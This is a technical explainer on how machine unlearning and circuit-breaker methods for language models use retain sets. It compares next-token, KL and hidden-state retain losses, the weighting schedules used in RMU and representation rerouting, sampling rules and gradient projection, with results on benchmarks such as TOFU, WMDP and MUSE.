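# Retain sets in machine unlearning and circuit breakers: what they contain, how they are weighted, and why omitted capabilities degrade

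## Why unlearning needs a retain set

Machine unlearning removes particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) reviews more than 180 papers. The targets include memorised private data, copyrighted text, knowledge that would help someone do serious harm, and unwanted behaviour such as socially biased answers.

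The hard part of unlearning is removing the target while leaving everything else alone. Most methods that change a model's weights therefore use two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should still handle as before. Gradient difference, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and circuit breakers all follow this design, although they disrupt the model on the forget set in different ways.

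### Parameters, hidden states and fine-tuning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the text. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which depends on the text and becomes the next layer's input.

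Training sets the model's parameters. For each token in the training text, the training program computes the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers first do this on an enormous corpus, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the process from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, chosen dataset. Unlearning in the methods above is fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

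*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a language model learns from one sentence is spread across billions of weights and mixed with everything else it learned, so it can't be deleted like a row in a database. The clean solution is to train a new model on all the data except the forget set. That is far too expensive for a large language model, so in practice people adjust the existing weights to try to approximate the result of retraining.

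### What a forget loss does on its own

The simplest adjustment is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the next-token loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. This damages the model for two separate reasons.

Unlearning needs a retain set partly because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. A training step that makes a sentence about one author less likely also changes weights that the model uses for other authors, for English grammar, and for answering questions in general. The forget loss doesn't measure that damage because it is computed only on the forget set.

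The loss that gradient ascent increases also has no maximum. It is about 0.7 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, about 13.8 at one in a million, and keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. The size of the steps makes this worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities, is p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The entry for the correct token therefore has size 1 minus its probability. In ordinary training that entry shrinks towards zero as the model gets the token right, so training settles down. Under gradient ascent it grows as the probability falls, so the push away from the text is strongest after the model can no longer recite it.

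Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analyzed gradient ascent on a small linear classifier. Each further step on an example that the classifier has already unlearned moves the weights by roughly the same amount, so their distance from the starting point can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, proved a related result for multilayer networks. If gradient ascent sends the loss to infinity, the logits also diverge, and either the last layer's weights or their gradients grow without limit. Real runs stop long before the loss becomes infinite, so the theorem describes a tendency but doesn't predict when a run will fail.

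The failure can come quickly. Much of the evidence comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. It also takes little compute to fine-tune a second model without the forgotten authors for comparison.

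When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 5% task, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. The forgetting score, which compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the authors to be forgotten, rose briefly and then dropped. That makes sense, since a model never trained on an author still answers questions about them in sentences rather than gibberish.

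Whether the model collapses depends on the task. In the TOFU experiments, forgetting 1% of the authors left general usefulness fairly stable, while the larger forget sets caused severe drops. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, later reran gradient ascent on several benchmarks and got mixed results. On one that tests memorised facts about entities, it cut verbatim recall from 1.000 to 0.394 but barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge (0.501 before, 0.503 after). On RWKU, a benchmark about well-known real people, a composite score for general ability fell from 63.5 to 24.5. A forget loss alone is therefore sometimes enough, but a developer can't tell from the loss when it has started to do harm.

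### The two-part objective

The usual remedy is to add a second term that registers the harm:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's parameters, which training adjusts to make the total small. Lowering L_forget disrupts the model on the forget set; in gradient difference, L_forget is the negative of the next-token loss. L_retain is low when the model still behaves properly on the retain set, which means predicting the text well in some methods and staying close to a frozen copy of the original model in others. λ is the retain weight. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same general form, with λ = 0 when no retain set is available, and Prenkaj and colleagues still use that form in 2026.

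At each step, the optimiser computes one weight change from a batch of forget examples and another from a batch of retain examples, then applies their weighted sum. Where the forget change would hurt performance on the retain examples, the retain change counteracts it. The combined update therefore mostly damages performance on the forget set and has little effect on the retain set. If no retain example exercises a skill, the retain change doesn't protect that skill, which causes much of the trouble with these methods.

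Maini and colleagues found that unlearning methods with access to retain data did better than methods that used only the forget set. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, general usefulness on TOFU was 0.454 after gradient ascent and 0.625 after gradient difference, which uses retain data. On RWKU the gain was much smaller, from 24.5 to 28.0, and the model had scored 63.5 before unlearning.

These weak results probably occur because the retain loss cannot fall below zero, while the negated forget loss has no lower bound. Training can therefore keep reducing the total loss by raising the loss on the forget set. Garg and colleagues saw weights grow excessively under gradient difference, and Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after only two passes over the forget set, even with methods that used retain data.

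Later methods changed the forget loss. Zhang and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with negative preference optimization, whose loss has a lower bound and whose gradient shrinks once the model has unlearned an example. RMU moves hidden states on forget text towards a fixed random vector, which gives the process an endpoint. These changes address the unbounded loss, but the knowledge to be forgotten still shares weights with the knowledge to be kept, and both methods keep a retain term. Zhang and colleagues got their best TOFU results with a retain term.

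The idea of preserving a model's performance on old data while it trains on something new long predates unlearning and comes from work on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they learn something else. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. They concluded that interference was catastrophic when the network trained on the tasks one after the other, but not when it trained on them together.

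That suggests an obvious fix called rehearsal, which stores some old examples and mixes them into the new training. In *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and Stone (2022) write the rehearsal objective as β times the loss on the new task plus (1 − β) times the loss on small stored samples from the earlier tasks. If the new task is to do badly on the forget set, this has the same form as the unlearning objective. Maini and colleagues credit gradient difference to that paper.

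In rehearsal, the developer has a list of earlier tasks and can draw a random sample from each before losing access to the data. A developer who wants a large language model to unlearn something usually has no such list, because the earlier tasks are whatever the model learned in pretraining.

### Three things called "retain set"

Researchers use "retain set" for three different collections of data, which are easy to confuse. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) contains an example that helps distinguish them. In it, a model has to forget facts about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist and historian born in Florence. The model should lose the link between Varchi and Florence but keep everything else about the city.

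| What "retain set" refers to | Forgetting Varchi | TOFU, forgetting 20 of the 200 authors |
|---|---|---|
| All the original training data except the forget set | Every other document in the pretraining corpus, including pages on Florence, recipes and computer code | 3,600 question-answer pairs about the other 180 authors |
| The sample used during unlearning | Some questions about Florence and about other Italian humanists, plus some general knowledge | One pair drawn at random from the 3,600 for each forget pair, so at most 400 in a pass |
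| The test of retention | Fresh questions about Florence, and a general test such as MMLU | Questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts |

The first meaning comes from defining unlearning by retraining. If the ideal result is a model trained on everything except the forget set, then that remaining data is the retain set. This works well in TOFU, where the relevant data is a list of 4,000 items, though the retain set there covers only the fine-tuning data. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that TOFU's retain set is a neighbour set, meaning data that resembles the forget set, and that separate questions test general knowledge. Prenkaj and colleagues note that practitioners lack full access to the remaining data for a deployed model, and it would be far too large to train on anyway.

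The definition fits hazardous knowledge less well. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or mounting attacks. The paper's first version had 4,157 questions, and the later release had 3,668. Li and colleagues define what to remove by subject rather than by a list of documents to subtract from the training data. They aim to remove expert-level virology, for instance, while keeping general biology. Deciding what the model should retain therefore requires judging which knowledge is worth keeping.

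The objective above uses the second meaning, since L_retain is an average over this sample only. The sample is usually small and stands in for a wider population of inputs, the retain distribution. Bushipaka and colleagues used 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, with 98 question-answer pairs to forget and 1,801 to retain. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), developers typically draw the forget and retain sets from pretraining corpora or from public data such as Wikipedia.

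The third meaning is the test set, which may look nothing like the training sample. For hazardous knowledge, the usual tests are WMDP and MMLU. A successful method lowers the WMDP score towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) is a current example. It uses Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set for training, and tests retention by MMLU accuracy, with a focus on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Because MMLU consists of exam questions rather than encyclopaedia prose, a good score is some evidence that training also preserves the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training sample.

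When the training sample and the test set overlap, that evidence disappears. Some researchers avoid the overlap; the TOFU experiments in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), for example, use 400 retain examples only for evaluation. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing on the training questions can matter. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using training data based on an earlier benchmark that tested retention on its own training questions. On those questions, gradient difference seemed to improve the model, raising accuracy from 27.7% to 44.9%. On unseen questions about closely related topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 13.6%. The gap was even wider with negative preference optimization, which raised accuracy from 27.7% to 76.5% on the training questions and lowered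 it from 36.0% to 20.8% on the unseen ones. With both methods, the model learned the retain questions but lost much of the related knowledge.

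## What the retain loss measures

A retain loss is a quantity that training minimizes to keep the model handling the retain set as it did before. Most methods measure one of three things on that set: how well the model predicts the text, how far its next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen original model, or how far its hidden states have moved. The choice affects when the loss starts to influence training and which changes to the model it doesn't measure.

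### Matching the text or matching the old predictions

Gradient difference uses the ordinary next-token loss, also called cross-entropy:

L_retain = average over retain tokens of −log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability under the current parameters. The whole objective is then

L = −(next-token loss on the forget set) + λ · (next-token loss on the retain set)

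*Unlearning or Obfuscating* (2024) sets λ to 1 and writes this objective as the retain average minus the forget average, hence "difference". Some papers use the abbreviation GD for the whole objective, while others use it for the retain term alone (gradient descent on the retain set). "NPO+GD" follows the second usage and means negative preference optimization with a next-token retain loss.

The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the two models:

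L_retain = average over retain tokens of Σ_v p_0(v) · log( p_0(v) / p_θ(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_0 is the frozen model's probability. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The retain text supplies only the contexts. The token that comes next in the text has no effect on the target, so if the original model gave a wrong answer, KL retention preserves it. *GRIP* (2026) describes this as holding the model close to its original behaviour rather than only to the labels. KL retention requires an extra pass through the frozen model for each retain batch. Both losses are still standard. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), for example, pairs each of them with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimization.

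Papers differ on which model goes first in the KL formula. Putting the frozen model first, as above, weights each token by its original probability, so the loss is large when the updated model gives little probability to a token that was originally likely. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses this order for that reason. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* puts the updated model first, which mainly penalises new probability on tokens that were originally unlikely. For example, if a token's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.001, its term is 0.2 × ln 200, or about 1.06, in the frozen-first sum and about −0.005 in the other. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.2 instead, the two figures swap. The order makes almost no difference for very small changes.

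*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses a variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's output distribution with the average of the two. Unlike KL, it has an upper limit, and the paper proves a tighter bound on its gradient.

### RMU and the distance between hidden states

Neither term in RMU involves the model's outputs. Both are squared distances between hidden states at one chosen layer, ℓ. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, restate the two losses, and together with the layer rule from Li and colleagues they give the following procedure:

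1. Make a frozen copy of the model and choose the layer ℓ.
2. Draw a random vector u with entries between 0 and 1, rescale it to length 1, and multiply it by a constant c. The target c·u stays the same for the whole run.
3. Run a batch of forget text through the model up to layer ℓ. The forget loss is the average of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖², where h_θ(x) is the hidden state of a token.
4. Run a batch of retain text through both models. The retain loss is the average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖², where h_0(x) is the frozen model's hidden state for the same token.
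5. Add the forget loss to λ times the retain loss, and update only the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.
6. Repeat with new batches.

Li and colleagues found that computing the loss at one layer, ℓ, and updating three layers was enough, and it saved memory on a 34-billion-parameter model. Layers after ℓ never change, because neither loss depends on them. With ℓ = 7, a setting Dang and colleagues used, the updated layers are 5, 6 and 7.

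The first version of the WMDP paper had a different forget term and called the method CUT, short for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. It aimed to give the model a novice's hidden states on hazardous topics. For a keyword such as "penetration testing", the frozen model processes one prompt telling it that it is a novice at the subject and another telling it that it is an expert. Subtracting the expert's hidden state from the novice's gives a control vector, v. The forget loss is then

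L_forget = average of ‖h_θ(x) − (h_0(x) + c·v)‖²

with v drawn at random at each step from a set of such vectors, one per keyword.

In CUT, each token's target is a shifted copy of its original hidden state. In RMU, every forget token has the same target regardless of the text, so if a model reached this target exactly, that layer would contain no information distinguishing one forget token from another. Dang and colleagues also tested a hybrid that keeps CUT's shifted copy but makes the shift random. All three methods use the same squared distance as the retain term.

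Values of c may not be comparable across papers. Dang and colleagues describe u as a unit vector, while *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* mentions only its random entries. If u isn't rescaled to unit length, a vector of 4,096 such entries (a common hidden-state size in 7-billion-parameter models) has a length of about 37, so the same c would put the target about 37 times as far from zero.

The choice of layer matters too. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tried layers 11, 22 and 33, found that disturbing layer 33 made unlearning unstable, and recommends a middle layer. Dang and colleagues argue for an earlier layer because deeper layers need a larger c, which made the model worse at answering harmless questions that contain a term from the forget set.

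Circuit breakers use almost the same retain term. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaced RMU's random target, which they said required extensive tuning of its scale, with a loss that makes harmful hidden states orthogonal to their original values. For the retain set, their representation rerouting (RR) algorithm uses

L_retain = ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖

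This is the distance itself instead of its square, which changes how hard the loss pulls when the gap is small.

### The gradient when training starts

A retain loss affects the weights only through its gradient. The table gives that gradient with respect to the logits for the two output losses, and with respect to the hidden state for the two distances. The vector e is 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. In the KL row, the frozen model's distribution is the first argument of the divergence.

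| Retain loss | Gradient | At the first step | As the gap to the frozen model closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | p_θ − e | p_0 − e, usually not zero | Approaches p_0 − e |
| KL divergence | p_θ − p_0 | Zero | Fades to zero |
| Squared distance (RMU) | 2(h_θ − h_0) | Zero | Fades to zero |
| Unsquared distance (RR) | (h_θ − h_0) / ‖h_θ − h_0‖ | Undefined; PyTorch returns zero | Keeps length 1 |

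For example, a retain sentence might read "The capital of Tuscany is Florence", and the original model might give "Florence" a probability of 0.7, "Pisa" 0.2, and all other tokens 0.1 combined. At the first step, the next-token loss has a gradient of −0.3 on the logit for "Florence" and +0.2 on the logit for "Pisa". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of "Florence" even though the model still matches the original. The KL loss has zero gradient at this step because it penalizes only differences from the original model.

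If unlearning then shifts the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the KL gradient becomes −0.2 for "Florence" and +0.2 for "Pisa", which pushes their probabilities back towards 0.7 and 0.2. The next-token gradient is larger, at −0.5 and +0.4, and would keep raising the probability of "Florence" past 0.7.

When the retain loss is a KL divergence or squared distance from the original model, its gradient starts at zero, so the first update comes entirely from the forget loss. The retain gradient remains small while the model is still close to the original. This matters little in a long run, since one step changes the weights very little, but it means these losses correct damage after it occurs rather than prevent it.

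The next-token loss affects the model from the start because it is ordinary training on the retain text. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) makes the same distinction between learning from the original data and keeping the model's original responses. The extra learning may offset some of the damage, but it also makes the retain loss a poor measure of what the model has kept. The loss can fall below its starting value while related knowledge disappears. This fits the Challenger results of Peleg and colleagues, where accuracy rose on the training questions and fell on unseen ones. KL and the two distances start at zero, their minimum, so they can't fall below their starting value. They can still return to zero on the training examples while the model gets worse elsewhere.

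Squaring the distance in the retain loss changes how the loss limits drift, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the forget loss pushes a retain hidden state in one direction with a constant force g. A squared-distance term with weight λ pulls back with force 2λ times the state's distance from its original value, so the state settles at a distance of g/(2λ). A larger λ shrinks this distance but never makes it zero. An unsquared term pulls back with a constant force λ, which holds the state in place if λ is greater than g but can't stop the drift at any distance if λ is smaller.

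Real forget gradients change throughout training, so neither outcome holds exactly. The unsquared loss also keeps pulling just as hard when the hidden state is close to its original value. With steps of a fixed size, the hidden state therefore tends to overshoot that value and jitter around it instead of settling.

### What each loss leaves free

At each position, the next-token loss constrains only the probability of the token that came next. In the Tuscany example, the model's probabilities could change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss would stay at 0.357 while KL rose from zero to about 0.07. KL therefore provides more information from the same text, particularly where several continuations are plausible.

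Some papers also compute the loss on only part of the text. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) averages both output losses over the answer tokens in each question-answer pair, so its retain loss doesn't directly constrain the model's predictions of the question tokens.

Both output losses allow a model's internal computation to change, because many different hidden states can produce the same next-token probabilities. Two models can therefore give the same outputs on every retain sentence while computing them differently. On other text, the internal changes may lead to different outputs, which neither loss would measure.

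Matching hidden states is stricter on the retain text than matching outputs with a KL loss. In RMU the layers after ℓ are the same in both models, so if the hidden states at ℓ match exactly at every position, the outputs must match too. In practice they match only approximately, and then the loss can be a poor measure of how much a change affects the output. Squared distance counts a shift of a given length equally in every direction, but the later layers may amplify a shift in one direction into a different answer, while an equally long shift in another has no effect. For a small shift δ, squared distance is δᵀδ, while KL is roughly ½ δᵀAδ, where the matrix A describes how strongly each direction affects the next-token probabilities. Hidden-state matching therefore penalizes some changes that don't affect the output, and may barely penalize small changes that do.

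The retain loss also constrains the updated layers only through the activations they produce at layer ℓ on the retain text. If a feature used for reading computer code never becomes active on that text, the three updated layers can change how they compute it without increasing the loss.

All of these losses measure the model only on the inputs they are computed on. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with gradient ascent and KL retention, in which the forget set covered Isaac Newton and the retain set covered Aristotle. After five epochs, the model still gave Aristotle's birthplace and birth date correctly. But it said it didn't know when or where Geoffrey Hinton, who was in neither set, was born, although it had answered this correctly before. By the tenth epoch, its answers about all three people were repetitions of one word.

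### Experiments that change only the retain loss

In an early comparison of the two output losses, next-token loss and KL, Ji and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 1 in every run. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, general usefulness after negative preference optimization was 0.26 without a retain loss, 0.53 with next-token loss and 0.32 with KL. On the 5% task, KL did better, with 0.48 against 0.44 for next-token loss. They also made a model forget Harry Potter text, using 400 paragraphs of web text as the retain set. Gradient ascent alone raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.8 to 48.1 on held-out Wikipedia articles. Adding next-token loss brought it down to 15.8 and adding KL brought it down to 17.6, so in this test the choice of retain loss mattered much less than having one.

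*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared all three families of retain loss, using negative preference optimization as the forget loss. It took the dot product of the training objective's gradient and the gradient of a performance measure to estimate whether a small training step would improve or reduce performance. Next-token loss and KL both helped retention, KL more strongly, while hidden-state matching was unstable. The paper recommends KL as the default.

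I would not read that as strong evidence against hidden-state matching.

The instability may come from the size of the retain term, because the paper added each term without its own weight and distances between hidden states are on a different scale from log-probabilities. The measure also predicts the effect of small steps and doesn't test the finished model.

The preference for KL over next-token loss doesn't hold for every forget loss. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning*, made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten well-known people. They combined four forget losses with three retain sets, ran each combination with both KL and next-token loss, and tested retention on three kinds of related question, which gives 36 comparisons. They tuned the training settings to keep the amount of forgetting similar. Next-token loss did better in 20 comparisons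 and KL in 16.

Which retain loss did better depended heavily on the forget loss. KL did better in all nine comparisons with negative preference optimization, while next-token loss did better in all nine with direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know" to the original answers. Results were mixed with the other two forget losses.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* ran similar pairs on several benchmarks. The table shows some of its retention scores, where higher is better. MUSE is a benchmark for removing copyrighted news and books. SimNPO is a simplified version of negative preference optimization whose forget loss doesn't use the frozen model.

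| Task | Forget loss | Before unlearning | Next-token retain loss | KL retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgetting 10% | Negative preference optimization | 75.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Real people | Gradient ascent | 61.4 | 21.8 | 43.7 |
| Real people | Negative preference optimization | 61.4 | 21.4 | 27.3 |
| MUSE News | Negative preference optimization | 55.5 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| MUSE News | SimNPO | 55.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
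| MUSE Books | SimNPO | 69.1 | 51.6 | 68.1 |

KL looks much better in three of these rows, but in two of them it was worse at forgetting. On real people, gradient ascent had a forgetting score of zero with KL and 65.7 with next-token loss. On MUSE Books, the KL model scored 46.9 on questions about the books it was meant to forget, down from 47.1 originally, while the next-token model fell to 36.7. SimNPO on MUSE News is better evidence for KL, because the two models remembered about the same amount of the forget set.

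The near-tie on TOFU probably occurs because the model has already memorised the retain answers. The frozen model therefore gives nearly all its probability to the correct token, so p_0 is almost the same as e and the two losses have almost the same gradient. A developer who uses ordinary web text or Wikipedia as the retain set shouldn't expect the losses to be so interchangeable.

Standard benchmarks can also miss the effect of changing the retain loss. Dang and colleagues kept Wikitext as the retain set and replaced KL with the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities. With negative preference optimization as the forget loss, the two versions scored within 1.4 points of each other on seven of eight general benchmarks. They then replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell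 by 50.9% with KL and 27.8% with squared error. With direct preference optimization as the forget loss, KL did better, with accuracy falling by 31.8% compared with 58.4% for squared error.

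## How the retain loss is weighted against the forget loss

The retain weight λ sets how strongly training favours a low retain loss over forgetting. If λ is too small, the model loses skills it should keep, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets anything. Most methods fix λ before training, while some change it on a schedule or recompute it at every step. How the data is sampled also affects the balance, although it doesn't appear in the objective.

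### Fixed weights and the size of each loss

*GRU* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) gives the usual retain weight as 1 for gradient difference and 1,200 for RMU. These weights multiply very different quantities, so RMU doesn't necessarily put 1,200 times more emphasis on retention.

In gradient difference, the forget and retain terms are both next-token losses, so a weight of 1 is a natural starting point, although Wang and colleagues note that the forget term tends to dominate.

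In RMU both terms are squared distances, but the forget distance starts out large and the retain distance starts at zero. Suppose the hidden states on forget text begin 20 units from the random target, and each unit they move shifts the hidden states on retain text 0.03 units from their original values. Halfway to the target, the forget loss is 10² = 100 and the retain loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Moving further lowers the forget loss at a rate of 20 per unit and raises the retain loss at 0.018 per unit. The retain term therefore needs a weight of about 1,100 to stop the movement at the halfway point. With a weight of 1, the hidden states on forget text would move almost 20 units.

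The 3% leak is invented, and training can change a real network's parameters in ways that disturb the retain text less. The example still shows why a retain loss based on squared distances needs a large weight, because squaring makes a small leak tiny.

A developer can't safely copy a weight from one method to another, or even between models, because its effect also depends on the other settings and the model. Doubling RMU's constant c roughly doubles the distance to a far-off target, so the same λ gives less protection. In circuit breakers, the forget loss is a cosine similarity, which never exceeds 1, while the retain loss is a distance that scales with the length of the hidden states. If another model's hidden states were twice as long, the same relative drift would double the retain loss and leave the forget loss unchanged.

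Wang and colleagues lowered RMU's retain weight from 1,200 to 100 because they had trouble training stably with the official code. Their RMU model scored 0.26 on WMDP's biosecurity questions, close to guessing, but its MMLU score fell from 0.58 before unlearning to 0.41. The comparison has no run at 1,200, so it doesn't show how much of that drop came from the lower weight.

### The schedule in circuit breakers

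Representation rerouting (RR) changes both weights during training. In the pseudocode from Zou and colleagues, the weights at step t of T are

forget weight = α(1 − t/2T), retain weight = α · t/2T

For Llama-3-8B they used α = 10 and T = 150, which gives the following values.

| Step | Forget weight | Retain weight | Retain weight ÷ forget weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
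| 150 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The loop begins at step 1, so the first update has a retain weight of about 0.03 instead of zero. Over the whole run, the forget loss gets about three times as much total weight as the retain loss. The constant α multiplies both terms, so the value of 5 that Zou and colleagues used for Mistral-7B gives the same ratios.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" starts with a large weight on the forget loss and then shifts towards the retain loss, with the stated aim of getting the best balance between circuit-breaking and retention. This order also suits the losses used in representation rerouting (RR). The retain loss is an unsquared distance, so its gradient is as large for small drifts as for large ones, and a large retain weight at the start could keep the model from changing. The forget loss falls to zero once the harmful hidden states are orthogonal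 to their original values, so later steps can repair damage on the retain set. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the paper's ablations vary the training data and the form of the forget loss, not the schedule.

### Sampling as a hidden weight

The retain loss is an average over sampled examples, so each example's weight depends on how often it is sampled. An example that is never sampled has zero weight, whatever the value of λ.

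Training usually draws one retain example for each forget example, so an epoch on TOFU's largest forget split uses 400 retain question-answer pairs. The TOFU experiments ran for five epochs, so training covers at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain pairs, as Bushipaka and colleagues point out. Reaching 2,000 requires draws without repeats, and independent random draws would cover only about 1,530 different pairs on average. On the smallest split, which has 40 pairs to forget, the maximum is 200 of 3,960, or 5%.

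The mix of examples in the retain set also affects the weighting. Bushipaka and colleagues used 1,801 retain pairs, of which 1,144 were about people in the same profession as the forgotten ones, 364 about things directly linked to them and 293 about general knowledge. If every pair appears equally often and λ is 1, the average loss on general knowledge has an effective weight of 293/1,801, or about 0.16. Adding more pairs about similar people would lower that weight even if λ stayed the same.

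They also compared four sampling rules. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the data, then trained it to forget the 98 pairs in the forget set, using four epochs and a batch size of 8:

- One-to-one, fixed: the same 98 retain pairs in every epoch.
- One-to-one, random: a new draw of 98 retain pairs in each epoch.
- Cyclic: all 1,801 retain pairs in each epoch, with the forget pairs repeating to keep up.
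- MELU (Modular Entity-Level Unlearning): the same as cyclic, except that the forget pairs about a person go only with retain pairs related to that person. General-knowledge pairs get a random partner.

The table lists the forgetting score first and the retention score second. Both combine word overlap, answer probability and similarity of meaning, and higher is better. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.30 on forgetting and 0.73 on retention.

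| Forget loss | One-to-one, fixed | One-to-one, random | Cyclic | MELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.70 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

One-to-one sampling barely made the model forget anything, and Bushipaka and colleagues call it inefficient. Most of the difference in the table probably comes from the amount of training, because an epoch is much shorter with one-to-one sampling. Four epochs take about 50 updates under that rule and about 900 under the other two, and each forget pair appears 4 times instead of about 74. When they ran direct preference optimization with random one-to-one sampling for 100 epochs, it reached 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on retention, about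 as good as MELU. That run presented 9,800 retain examples, compared with 7,204 for four cyclic epochs. They made this check with only one forget loss.

Cyclic sampling and MELU are easier to compare because their runs have the same length. With direct preference optimization, MELU raised forgetting by 0.12 and lowered retention by 0.01 relative to cyclic sampling. With gradient difference, it raised retention by 0.05 but lowered forgetting by 0.08. The two rules were nearly equal with negative preference optimization. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that related pairs make the gradient less noisy, but say they can't explain the result.

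Peleg and colleagues instead paired each retain question with a forget question in the same format, such as a paraphrase or a fill-in-the-blank sentence. They found that this helped every method they tested.

### Projecting conflicting gradients

A fixed weight applies the same correction whether or not the two losses conflict. Gradient projection makes a correction only when they do.

Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget loss and retain loss with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step of size η against g_f changes the retain loss by about −η(g_f · g_r). If the dot product is negative, the step makes retention worse. GRU (Gradient Rectified Unlearning), the method from Wang and colleagues, then replaces the forget gradient with

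g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of g_f that points against g_r. If the dot product is zero or positive, GRU leaves g_f alone.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_f = (−3, 4) and g_r = (1, 0). Their dot product is −3, so GRU changes the forget gradient to (0, 4), which is the same as adding 3 × g_r to g_f. GRU is therefore equivalent to a retain weight that changes at every step and is always the smallest that avoids raising the retain loss, to a first approximation. A fixed weight of 1 would give (−2, 4) and still raise the retain loss. With a fixed weight of 10, the result would be (7, 4), and much of the step would go toward lowering the retain loss.

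Small batches give a noisy estimate of g_r, so GRU uses a running average over recent batches. It also limits the length of the corrected gradient. The correction can slow forgetting, and it removes the forget step entirely if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The guarantee for the retain loss holds only for small steps along the corrected gradient. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update separately, so the actual steps could still raise the retain loss.

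PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training one model on several tasks, adjusts both gradients when they conflict. It removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. In the example, the forget gradient becomes (0, 4), the retain gradient becomes (0.64, 0.48), and the combined update is (0.64, 4.48). PCGrad therefore also lowers the retain loss, whereas GRU uses the retain gradient only to correct the forget gradient.

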